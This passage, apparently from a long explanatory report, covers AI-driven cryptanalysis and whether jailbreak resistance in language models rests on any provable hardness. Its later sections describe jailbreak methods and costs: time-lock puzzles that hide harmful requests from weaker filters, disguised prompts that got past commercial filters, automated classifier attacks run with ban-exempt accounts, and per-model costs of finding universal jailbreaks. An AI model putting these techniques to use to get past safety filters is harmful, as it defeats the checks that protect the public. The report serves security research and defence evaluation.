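At the end of November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security said it was reviewing the claim (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). By 3 December, experts interviewed by Geller had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

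However, the public evidence may be incomplete. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a joint statement of 2 December by US agencies. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not identify the discoveries. An outsider who judges an assumption by the lack of published attacks now relies partly on AI companies and governments to publish what they find.

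### The post-quantum assumptions

A large quantum computer would factor RSA numbers quickly, so organizations are moving to post-quantum schemes, which should resist such machines. NIST's main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose regular algebraic pattern makes the schemes efficient. Chrome and Safari already support ML-KEM.

In November 2026 Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Its running time is n^O(log n) when the number of structured components stays fixed and the size n of each one grows, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers. Cryptographers had expected exponential growth, which is far faster. However, the main standards keep n at 256 and gain security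 by adding components.

The actual number of operations is also far higher than the formula might suggest, because the notation hides a constant in the exponent that depends on the number of components. CIRG estimated the full count for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA at far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Known attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are impractical.

Both standards therefore remain unbroken in practice. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organizations that use them to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes. But the long-term case for them is weaker. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, though it is not yet known whether those will make the standards themselves easier to break.

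The same search strengthened the assumption behind mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give an attacker less to exploit. Anthropic reported no improved attack on these systems, quantum or classical, and some of its other results put them on a firmer theoretical footing. CIRG counts both as meaningful evidence in their favour. It also asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort went into each. A failed AI search could then be better evidence of security than a failed human one, because someone can repeat it with a newer model and measure the effort.

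### Beliefs that AI has overturned

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the clearest case of a hardness assumption that AI has refuted. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999, and other researchers derived many results from it. OpenAI and Anthropic announced separate refutations on the same day in October 2026.

The refutations give an attacker almost nothing to use directly. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only on formulas with more than 10^10000 variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that its algorithm tries every possibility whenever a formula has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger formula. But a refutation can still help attackers indirectly, and CIRG mentions that researchers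 have already used OpenAI's to obtain slightly faster classical attacks on structured lattices.

OpenAI's new method for multiplying integers is a similar case. Many experts believed that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new running time as roughly n (log n)^0.9999999999999. Even for numbers with 10^80 digits, this saves less than a trillionth of the running time. No cipher depended on the conjectured bound, but it had the same kind of support as many hardness assumptions, in that decades of work had produced nothing faster.

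Experts have also been too optimistic about algorithms. Many believed that an ideal method could multiply two n × n matrices in little more than n^2 steps. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's November proof that the true exponent is exactly 9/4. The proof rules out any faster method, and Aaronson had expected proofs of this kind to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP. So AI might eventually replace some hardness assumptions with theorems. It has not done so for any assumption that practical cryptography uses, and P versus NP was still open in late November.

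### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on which hardness assumptions are true. The worlds differ in how much cryptography is possible.

| World | What is true there | What cryptography is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something with much the same effect | Only the kinds that need no hardness assumption |
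| Heuristica | Some NP problems have hard instances, but people can rarely find them | Essentially the same |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but not together with their solutions | Essentially the same |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Encryption with shared secret keys, and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | All of the above, and strangers can agree on a secret key over an open line |

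In October 2026, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. This was one of the year's most celebrated AI proofs, but it does little for cryptography. It implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to approximate the best solution even slightly better than standard methods do. This is only worst-case hardness, and the hard instances could be so rare that nobody ever encounters one. The theorem is therefore compatible with Heuristica, the world where randomly chosen keys provide no security.

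Most cryptographers think we live in Cryptomania, where secure public-key encryption is possible. The AI attacks of 2026 bear mainly on whether we might instead live in Minicrypt, where secure symmetric ciphers exist but secure public-key encryption does not. Public-key encryption needs a problem with a trapdoor, a secret that makes the problem easy for whoever holds it and leaves it hard for everyone else. Green points out that people have found only a handful of suitable problems, all with a convenient mathematical structure, and that too few people have studied them to rule out better attacks. Symmetric ciphers such as AES have no trapdoor, and their designers deliberately make them messy. Green expects extra intelligence alone to make much less progress against them.

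Minicrypt might be enough for robust machine learning. The robust classifier that Garg and colleagues built needs signatures but no public-key encryption, and signatures require only one-way functions. NIST has standardized a signature scheme, SLH-DSA, whose security depends only on hash functions. Its signatures are much longer than those of the lattice schemes, but it could remain secure even if an AI system broke every structured problem in public-key cryptography.

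### Cryptography that needs no hardness assumption

Some cryptography would survive even in Algorithmica. The simplest example is the one-time pad, which Claude Shannon proved secure in the 1940s. The sender and receiver share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message. The sender flips each message bit wherever the key has a 1, and the receiver flips the same bits back. If the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, an eavesdropper sees 1101. Each of the 16 possible four-bit messages would produce 1101 under exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely. The eavesdropper therefore learns nothing about the message except its length, however intelligent it is and however much computation it uses.

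Message authentication, which detects tampering, can have similar protection. Take a large prime p, and let the two parties share two secret random numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1. To authenticate a message, written as a number m smaller than p, the sender attaches the tag

t = a × m + b (mod p).

An attacker who sees m and t and wants to substitute another message m′ needs the tag t + a × (m′ − m). The pair m and t is consistent with every value of a, and each value gives a different tag for m′. The attacker can therefore only guess, and a guess is right with probability 1/p. With p = 2^127 − 1, an attacker making a billion guesses a second for ten billion years would have about a two-in-a-trillion chance of success.

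The drawback of both methods is their keys. A one-time pad uses up a gigabyte of key for each gigabyte of message, and reusing the key voids the guarantee. The authentication scheme needs fresh random numbers for each message, though refinements reduce how many. The parties must also have shared the keys safely beforehand, which rules out most dealings between strangers on the internet.

A classifier could in principle use such tags in place of signatures, if it shared secret keys with whoever produced its inputs. An attacker who altered an input would then have to guess a tag, even if P = NP. But this works only when every legitimate input comes from a trusted source that can tag it. A public language model has to answer requests from strangers, including the attacker.

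## Is there any proven hardness behind the safeguards on AI models?

Nobody has proved that jailbreaking a deployed language model is hard, even assuming that factoring or forging signatures is hard. A proof of this kind does exist for the classifier that Garg and colleagues protected with signatures.

### What a proof would need

The proof for signatures defines failure exactly, as a forged signature, which anyone with the public key can check. For a jailbreak, someone has to decide what counts as harmful help. The usual goal is agreement with human values, but the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser told Quanta Magazine, "I don't even know what that means" (*Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, 2025). *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) finds no universal definition of bad behaviour either, and defines failure relative to the policy of whichever organization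 runs the model. Someone applying that policy must still decide whether a particular answer is school chemistry or help with a weapon.

Narrow failures are easier to define. If a developer puts a random 128-bit password in a model's instructions and tells the model never to reveal it, the safeguard fails when an attacker obtains the password. To prove that this is hard, the developer would still need a reduction, a program that turns any successful attack into a solution to a problem assumed hard. The signature classifier has one, since a successful attack on it always includes a forgery. A prompt that gets a model to reveal its password doesn't contain a forged signature or the factors of a large number. Refusal training adjusts a model's weights until it refuses the developer's sample requests, and safety classifiers learn from labelled examples in much the same way. Neither process builds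 a hard problem into the system, so an attacker doesn't have to solve one.

The developer would also need a security parameter, a setting that multiplies the attacker's work by a predictable factor, as each extra bit does in an encryption key. A larger classifier or more training examples may well make attacks harder, but nobody has shown that either has this effect. Stacking filters doesn't guarantee it either. Three filters that each missed 10% of harmful requests independently would together miss only 0.1%, but attackers don't choose their requests at random, and a disguise that defeats all three filters gets through every time.

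For many existing systems, any guarantee would also be fairly weak. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, so a guarantee for those systems could hold only against attackers who put in less effort than the testers did.

Finally, the proof would almost certainly rest on an unproved assumption, because even P ≠ NP is still open. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt to settle the question with AI agents. After about twenty hours the agents had produced 457 machine-checked lemmas, but Maier sees no sign that an answer is any closer.

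### Why NP-hardness is not enough

In one sense, attacking a neural network is already known to be hard. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input. (ReLU networks are a common type, built from units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero.)

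The usual way to prove such a result is to build a network that encodes a logic puzzle. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, starts with a formula made of m clauses, each of which is true if at least one of its three conditions holds. The matching network has four hidden units per clause, and its largest possible output is

(m − u) / 3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment of true and false values leaves unsatisfied. With 600 clauses, a formula that someone can satisfy completely gives a maximum of 200. If every assignment leaves at least 60 clauses unsatisfied, the maximum is at most 180. Anyone who can tell whether some input pushes the output above 190 can therefore tell the two kinds of formula apart, and that is NP-hard.

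This hardness can persist even when the weights are not perfectly tuned. Soltanalian added random noise of about 0.0005 to every weight and proved that no exact method is efficient on all the resulting networks, assuming that randomized algorithms cannot efficiently solve every problem in NP. But the proof begins with a network built to be difficult, and Soltanalian does not claim that ordinary trained networks are difficult too.

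In experiments, ordinary networks are not very hard to attack. Marro and Lombardi ran seven standard attacks, which use shortcuts instead of exhaustive search, on small networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. These networks were small enough that they could also compute the true nearest adversarial example. On average, the best attack result overestimated the distance to it by only 2% to 5%. An attacker needs only an example that is near enough, not the nearest one.

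In the early days of public-key encryption, cryptographers made the mistake of treating a problem's worst-case hardness as evidence that a system based on it was secure. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a system based on the knapsack problem, which is to find the numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The problem is NP-complete in general, but the rightful recipient had to be able to solve it, so the system used easy lists in disguise. In 1984 Adi Shamir published a polynomial-time attack. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) describes a clearer case, a system designed by Shimon Even, Abraham Lempel and Yacov Yacobi. An attack that worked on every key would solve an NP-complete problem, but an efficient attack could break almost all keys.

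A long average attack time is no protection either, as Shamir pointed out in 1979. Suppose an attack takes a billion years on one third of keys and one second on the rest. The average is over 300 million years, but the attacker breaks two keys out of three almost immediately. The modern definition of a one-way function therefore requires every efficient attack to fail on all but a negligible share of random instances. The same reasoning applies to a safeguard that is very hard to break for most harmful requests but easy to break for a few.

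In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed that random instances of a certain lattice problem are at least as hard as the worst instances of a related one, so an attacker who could solve typical instances of the first could solve every instance of the second. No comparable result ties the difficulty of jailbreaking a trained language model to the worst case of any problem.

In the worst case, training a network to resist attacks appears to be harder than attacking it. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding weights that make a network robust around even one input belongs to a class of problems that most theorists believe is harder than NP. They also showed that the defender can reverse this advantage by running an attack on each incoming input to measure how much it must change before the network gives a different answer. If that search is exact, no change within the chosen distance can succeed, and an attacker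 who makes larger changes faces the harder class of problem. But the defender then has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input, and the attacker's problem is again only known to be hard in the worst case.

### A polynomial-time attack on independent inputs

As *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* shows, hardness cannot protect tasks whose n input parts vary independently (a product distribution) when the attacker's budget counts altered parts (Hamming distance). The theorem also bounds the number of changes an attacker needs. If a classifier errs on a share μ of ordinary inputs, a polynomial-time attacker can raise its error to any chosen level ρ by changing, on average, at most

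(2/μ) × √(n × ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

parts. The attacker needs no access to the classifier's weights. It only has to query the classifier, look up correct answers and draw more inputs.

The attack goes through the input's n parts in order, tracking the chance that the input will be misclassified if the remaining parts are drawn at random. The attacker estimates this chance by trying many random completions. The attacker replaces the current part if some replacement would raise the chance by at least roughly 1/√n, or if keeping the existing value would noticeably lower it. Every other part stays as it was. Since the chance cannot rise above 1, roughly √n replacements are enough, and √n becomes a tiny fraction of n as inputs get longer.

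The bound is much weaker at realistic sizes. For an input with a million parts and a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, raising the error to 99% takes at most about 46,000 changes, or 4.6% of the input. If the classifier is wrong only 1% of the time, the figure is 46%. If it is wrong less than about 0.5% of the time, the bound exceeds the length of the input and gives no information. The running time in the proof grows as n^12, which for a million parts is 10^72 steps. A practical attacker would presumably find a faster method, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

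The theorem doesn't show that jailbreaks are easy to find. Its assumption of independence excludes prompts as well as photographs, because each word in a prompt depends heavily on the words around it. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody also left open whether similar attacks exist for other ways of measuring distance, and Garg and colleagues later pursued this question by looking for tasks where hardness does help.

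### When hardness helps the attacker

Cryptography can also work against safeguards. Suppose a company does not trust a powerful model and puts a filter in front of it to block harmful prompts. The filter has to use less computation than the model, since otherwise the company could use the filter's own abilities instead of the model. It also has to let harmless prompts through.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that such a filter cannot work for every model, assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model for which an attacker can efficiently generate prompts that produce harmful output and that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones.

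A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the classic version in 1996. It hides a message behind the number

r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the best known method is to start with r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. Someone who knows the primes p and q can first reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). For a 2048-bit n, the whole calculation then takes a few thousand multiplications, even if t is a billion.

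In the proof, a puzzle hides the harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent. A filter that can run only a million steps cannot detect a request that takes a billion steps to uncover. The model can run that many steps, so it uncovers the request and carries it out.

Hardness helps the attacker here because the attacker makes the puzzle and knows the shortcut. With encryption, the defender chooses the key and the attacker has to work without it. A public model must accept text from strangers, which lets the attacker choose the hard problem. An AI system that found a fast way to factor would therefore weaken this attack and help the filter, although newer time-lock puzzles based on lattices might remain hard.

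Faster hardware alone would not help the filter much. As *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) points out, most such puzzles fix a number of steps and not a length of time, so faster machines solve them sooner, and in 2019 someone solved a puzzle meant to last until 2034. But if the filter and the model run on the same machines, both speed up together, so the filter's success depends on how much of the total computation the developer gives it.

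Ball and colleagues extended the result to other kinds of filter.

| Filter's task | What the attack relies on | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block harmful prompts | A model that opens time-lock puzzles | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| Block harmful prompts | A secret key shared by attacker and model | One-way functions exist | All polynomial-time filters |
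| Block harmful prompts | A public key belonging to the model | Public-key encryption exists | All polynomial-time filters |
| Block harmful answers | Answers whose harm is hard to recognize | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient filters, even some slower than the model |
| Rewrite prompts to make them safe | A hidden mark that survives the rewriting | A suitable watermarking scheme exists | Efficient filters limited to those edits |

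One objection is that these models are artificial. The theorem states that some model defeats every fast filter, and the model in the proof checks each prompt for a hidden puzzle and obeys whatever it finds. No commercial developer sets out to build such a model, and a real model with refusal training might uncover a hidden request and then refuse it. The theorem also concerns only filters that treat the model as a black box, so it doesn't apply to safeguards that examine the model's internal activity.

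Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but they argue that attackers have exploited supposedly artificial flaws before. In 2016 someone stole more than $60 million through a weakness in Ethereum contracts previously regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't show how often real models behave like the one in the proof.

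The result about filtering answers is harder to apply to weapons. As Ball and colleagues note, filtering answers is easy whenever harmful answers are easy to recognize. A filter can usually read instructions that a non-expert can follow. Their own example is a less obvious harm, a complicated business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain customers.

Some practical evidence suggests that the gap in capacity between filter and model matters. Quanta Magazine reports that in October 2025 the Berkeley researcher Jaiden Fairoze and collaborators got requests past the filters on Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by disguising them in a way that the models could read but the filters could not. The disguise was simple, and Fairoze said that the team "didn't really use any actual cryptography", so a somewhat stronger filter could have read it too. The experiment shows that those filters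 had too little capacity, which the developers could fix at some expense. Neither the experiment nor the theorems show what an attack on a typical system costs.

### An argument from Gödel

In June 2026 NIST announced a broader result by Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Vassilev argues that most earlier impossibility results, including some that use cryptography, depend on assumptions unlikely to hold in practice. The only assumption in the new proof is that AI systems compute. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

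The step from the theorem to jailbreaks is doubtful, however. The unprovable statement in Vassilev's proof is that every program that prints a certain blocked prompt is longer than a given length. A guardrail can block the prompt without knowing the length of the shortest such program. A filter that blocks everything is a counterexample to the broad claim, unless the claim also requires the system to stay useful, and the proof doesn't use that requirement.

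Vassilev's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the proof, is to keep searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". So even on this view, developers should aim for a high attack cost.

### CAPTCHAs and the machines of 2003

Websites have relied on the limits of AI for security before. In November 1999, Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted thousands of times. MIT won with 21,156 votes to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, while every other school got fewer than 1,000. To block such programs, websites began asking visitors to read distorted words that people could read but programs at the time could not.

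In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues gave CAPTCHAs a theory modelled on cryptography. At least a share α of people (say 95%) must pass with probability above β (say 0.9), and any program that passes with probability above η (say 0.1) must be convertible into a solver for a hard AI problem. The test's code must be public, so that its security cannot depend on a secret database.

CAPTCHAs therefore had an exact definition of failure and a reduction, both of which today's safeguards lack. The weakness of CAPTCHAs was the hardness assumption. Von Ahn and colleagues called an AI problem hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that a solution is hard to find. They saw that they could not hope to prove that every program fails a test that people pass, because the human brain, viewed as a program, passes it. They also acknowledged that many AI researchers expected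 every such problem to be solved eventually.

They defended the approach by arguing that either the test keeps programs out or someone breaks it by solving a useful AI problem, such as reading distorted text. Fast factoring, by contrast, is useful mainly for breaking codes. The argument is reasonable for society as a whole, but a website that depended on the test would still lose its protection if someone broke it.

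Von Ahn and colleagues knew that AI problems have no security parameter, and suggested repeating the test as a rough substitute. Suppose a person passes each round 90% of the time and a program 10%. If visitors must pass at least three rounds out of five, people get in 99.1% of the time and the program 0.9%. This works well while the gap is wide, but the number of rounds grows as

1 / (β − η)^2.

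Once the program passes 80% of single rounds, the website needs about 265 rounds to tell the program from a person equally well, which is more than any visitor will tolerate. When the program is as good as a person, no number of rounds is enough, whereas longer cryptographic keys keep working as computers get faster.

Software can now read distorted text, but websites could replace the old tests because a CAPTCHA only has to work at the moment someone answers it. For example, a program written in 2010 can't cast fake votes in a poll that closed in 1999. Developers who host their own models have some of this advantage, since they can replace a safeguard when attacks improve. Once a developer has published a model's weights, though, any safeguards built into them have to withstand whatever attackers use later.

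The argument about the human brain applies to jailbreaks too. When a skilled tester finds one, the search is clearly possible for a person with a computer, and there is no known reason why a machine could not do it. If no efficient algorithm can forge signatures in a given scheme, that will still be true in 2040. By contrast, no program in 2003 could read the distorted words that kept bots out, but programs can now read the same words.

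## What does it cost to break a deployed safeguard?

Nobody can prove that jailbreaks are hard to find, so developers and governments have people search for them and record what the search required. They may count expert hours, prize money, queries or dollars. These measures can differ widely for the same model because each leaves out part of what an attack requires.

### Expert hours

AISI mostly reports how long its own experts need to break a safeguard. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended categories. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards with a universal jailbreak. Getting past the later model's safeguards took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

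Other models and other kinds of request improved much less. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that some recent models took the team about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours, depending on the developer. One model took about 5 hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI attributes the gains to developers' work on defences, not to the models becoming more capable. In a public attack competition, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

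The 40-fold rise partly reflects a difference in the work involved. The expert found and applied an already public attack for the earlier model, while the later one required developing a new attack. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time someone had spent discovering the public attack. The improvement is still real, but the effort needed to discover an attack may have risen by much less than a factor of 40.

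AISI's results from 2026 mostly concern hacking. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. OpenAI had given the same figure in April for GPT-5.5, where the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI reported, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

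The earlier, 7-hour result was for biology and the 6-hour result was for hacking, so the difference between them doesn't show that safeguards weakened. Six hours for hacking is long compared with the 10 minutes that non-biological requests took on the model Davies described.

Time is a "pretty rough metric", as Davies puts it, partly because an hour of expert work can include a lot of machine work. A New York Times reporter watched the team run a custom algorithm that sent thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot after it refused a request. The price of an hour also varies. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Over 1,800 working hours, that is $108 an hour, so six hours cost about $650. But many of these people turned down multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies. At $2 million a year, the same six hours would cost about $6,700. Someone without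 their experience might need weeks, or never succeed.

### Bounties

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by its Constitutional Classifiers for a week. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 to the first to get them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four participants got all eight answers, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

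That one jailbreak cost $20,000 if we count only the prize, or about $400,000 if we count all the participants' time at AISI's rate of $108 an hour. The winners were a team of two in a seven-day contest, so they could have worked at most 336 hours between them, less than a tenth of the total time. Much of the other participants' effort probably went into repeating one another's failures, which a single well-organized attacker could partly avoid.

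The effort per success also depends on how success is defined. The contest took about 925 hours per success if all four successes count, and 3,700 if only one does. Any of the four would have been enough for an attacker who needed only those eight answers.

A bounty also misses jailbreaks found by people who plan to use or sell them, since they have little reason to hand them over for $20,000. If the contest had ended after five days, Anthropic would have had a lot of failed effort to report and no sign that success was so close.

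### Success rates and dollars

Developers often publish a refusal rate, which is easier to measure than the cost of an attack. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent chance of getting through, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average against Astra and between 2 and 3 against Sol. That is about five times as many, but 12 attempts are still very few. In practice the attempts are not independent, and other safeguards also check the request, so a defender can't work out the cost of an attack from a refusal rate alone.

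For the dollar costs in the *AI Security Leaderboard*, testers at the research nonprofit FAR.AI built jailbreaks by combining 67 known techniques, and counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or hacking. The expected cost of finding one is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried.

A full test takes about 100 requests per combination. Screening each combination on 8 requests first, and fully testing only those that work on at least 4, cuts the estimated cost for hacking requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro from about $6,200 to $581.

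In July 2026 the four leading models gave these results across all domains:

| Model | Average cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 combinations chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000, if one exists | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000, if one exists | 0 | 0 |

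If one model refuses, an attacker can try another. So when all four models could give the help an attacker wants, getting it costs closer to $58 than to $14,000, no matter how well the best developers defend their own systems.

The dollar figures leave out expertise. About 6% of random combinations worked against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those an experienced red-teamer chose. The expert's years of practice replaced most of the search. The figures also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) acknowledges.

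The $14,000 is a lower bound only for this kind of search. When none of 1,000 random combinations from the pool works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would. That bound doesn't cover attacks outside the pool, and FAR.AI deliberately excluded methods that adapt an attack to the target's responses, which can work better against strong safeguards. AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, which would cost hundreds of dollars at their salaries. But they had help that an ordinary attacker lacks, and OpenAI had worked on blocking those jailbreaks before FAR.AI tested the model.

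Computing power is also hard to convert into expert time. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost more than $700,000. The best jailbreak it found initially let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks, but none after OpenAI added protections.

### The cost of discovery and the cost of use

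In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210. These are the lowest published figures for safeguards of this quality, but they cover only the queries, not the months AISI spent developing the attack. The attack needed 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The classifiers flagged many of these queries, but the accounts sending them were exempt from bans.

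It helps to separate the cost of discovering an attack from the cost of each use:

C = F + kc.

Here C is the total cost, F is the fixed cost of discovery, k is the number of uses, and c is the marginal cost of one more use. The average cost per use is F/k + c, which approaches c as k grows. If a use means running AISI's attack against one classifier, the $330 and $210 are part of c, and the months of development are F.

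Suppose F is $200,000, roughly the cost of two researchers for six months at the top of AISI's ordinary pay scale, and c is $330. If several attackers share the discovery and each uses it once, the cost per attacker falls quickly:

| Attackers sharing the discovery | Total cost | Cost per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,330 | $200,330 |
| 10 | $203,300 | $20,330 |
| 100 | $233,000 | $2,330 |
| 1,000 | $530,000 | $530 |

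Attackers rarely split F this way. More often, one person or institution bears all of it, and everyone who obtains the attack later bears only c. The 10 minutes AISI needed for the earlier of its two models were almost entirely marginal cost, because someone else had already found the attack.

However, c includes more than the price of queries. AISI published a description of its attack but withheld the code and some details. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. Four weeks of that researcher's time would cost about $15,000 at AISI's top salary. Adding this to c raises the cost per attacker in the last row from $530 to about $15,500. Withholding the code therefore gives some protection, but only until somebody writes a version that others can run.

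AI mainly reduces F, because discovery is largely expert work and AI agents can do some of it. AI can also reduce the labour in c, for example by turning a published description into working code. It has less effect on the price of each query, which the developer sets, although a better search may need fewer queries.

Lowering F helps a lone attacker most. If AI cut F from $200,000 to $20,000, the lone attacker's cost would drop from $200,330 to $20,330, the same as if ten people had split the original $200,000. An attacker in the group of 1,000 would save only $180. Developers also tend to block jailbreaks that circulate widely, so sharing an attack shortens its useful life. Someone who can afford to discover an attack alone can keep it secret, and the developer may take longer to learn of it.

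### When human testing overstates the cost

People spent about 3,700 hours attacking a classifier and found one universal jailbreak. An automated attack later broke the same kind of classifier with $330 of queries. Comparing $400,000 of people's time with $330 exaggerates the difference, because the $330 leaves out F. But even with F included, the human test was a poor guide to what a machine could do.

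One reason is that people cannot send enough queries. Participants in Anthropic's contest averaged about 80 chats an hour. At that rate, one person would need more than 8,000 hours, or over four working years, to send 660,000 queries. A program can send them in parallel for about a twentieth of a cent each. Attacks that need this many queries are impractical by hand, so more human testers would probably not have revealed them. The contest measured how hard it was to find the kind of jailbreak that people look for.

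The overestimate also grows if the attack works on more than one system. People who break one model's safeguards often have to start almost from scratch on the next. But AISI's attack is a general procedure, and AISI expects it to be very difficult to stop by improving the classifier alone. If a developer replaces a classifier, an attacker who has the procedure incurs c again but not F.

### When exemptions understate the cost

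Testers usually work under conditions that make attacks easier, because they aim to find weaknesses quickly. In the 2025 contest, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slow and may be dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have updated them and investigated suspicious users. When AISI tested GPT-5.6, it could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitoring system's reasoning, and the classifiers' decisions as they happened.

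Exemption from bans may matter even more for an attack that depends on huge numbers of queries. AISI notes that repeated flags on standard accounts would probably lead to a ban. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system raised flags and that the company closed an account after 100 flags. The attack would use up 3,300 accounts, which at $5 each would cost $16,500, or 50 times as much as the queries. Closing accounts after 10 flags would raise that to 33,000 accounts and $165,000. Opening so many similar accounts could also attract attention, and the developer might fix the weakness before the search finished.

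These extra costs are part of c, so real attackers may have to incur them again for every new system, even if they got the attack for free. But the costs apply only while the developer controls access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a private copy, with no accounts to ban and no monitoring they can't switch off. AISI found that basic techniques could then remove the model's refusal training at low cost.

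## How well do AI systems invent attacks on their own?

AISI's researchers spent months developing the automated attack that got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. If AI had done that work, the fixed cost of discovery would have been much lower. AI can take on three different roles in an attack:

- A model can write attack prompts, following a procedure that people designed.
- An agent, meaning a model that can run programs and act on the results, can adapt known methods to break a particular defence.
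- An agent can design new attack algorithms, which anyone can then run against many systems.

Researchers have tested all three roles, mostly on systems with fewer protections than a commercial service has.

### Models that write attack prompts

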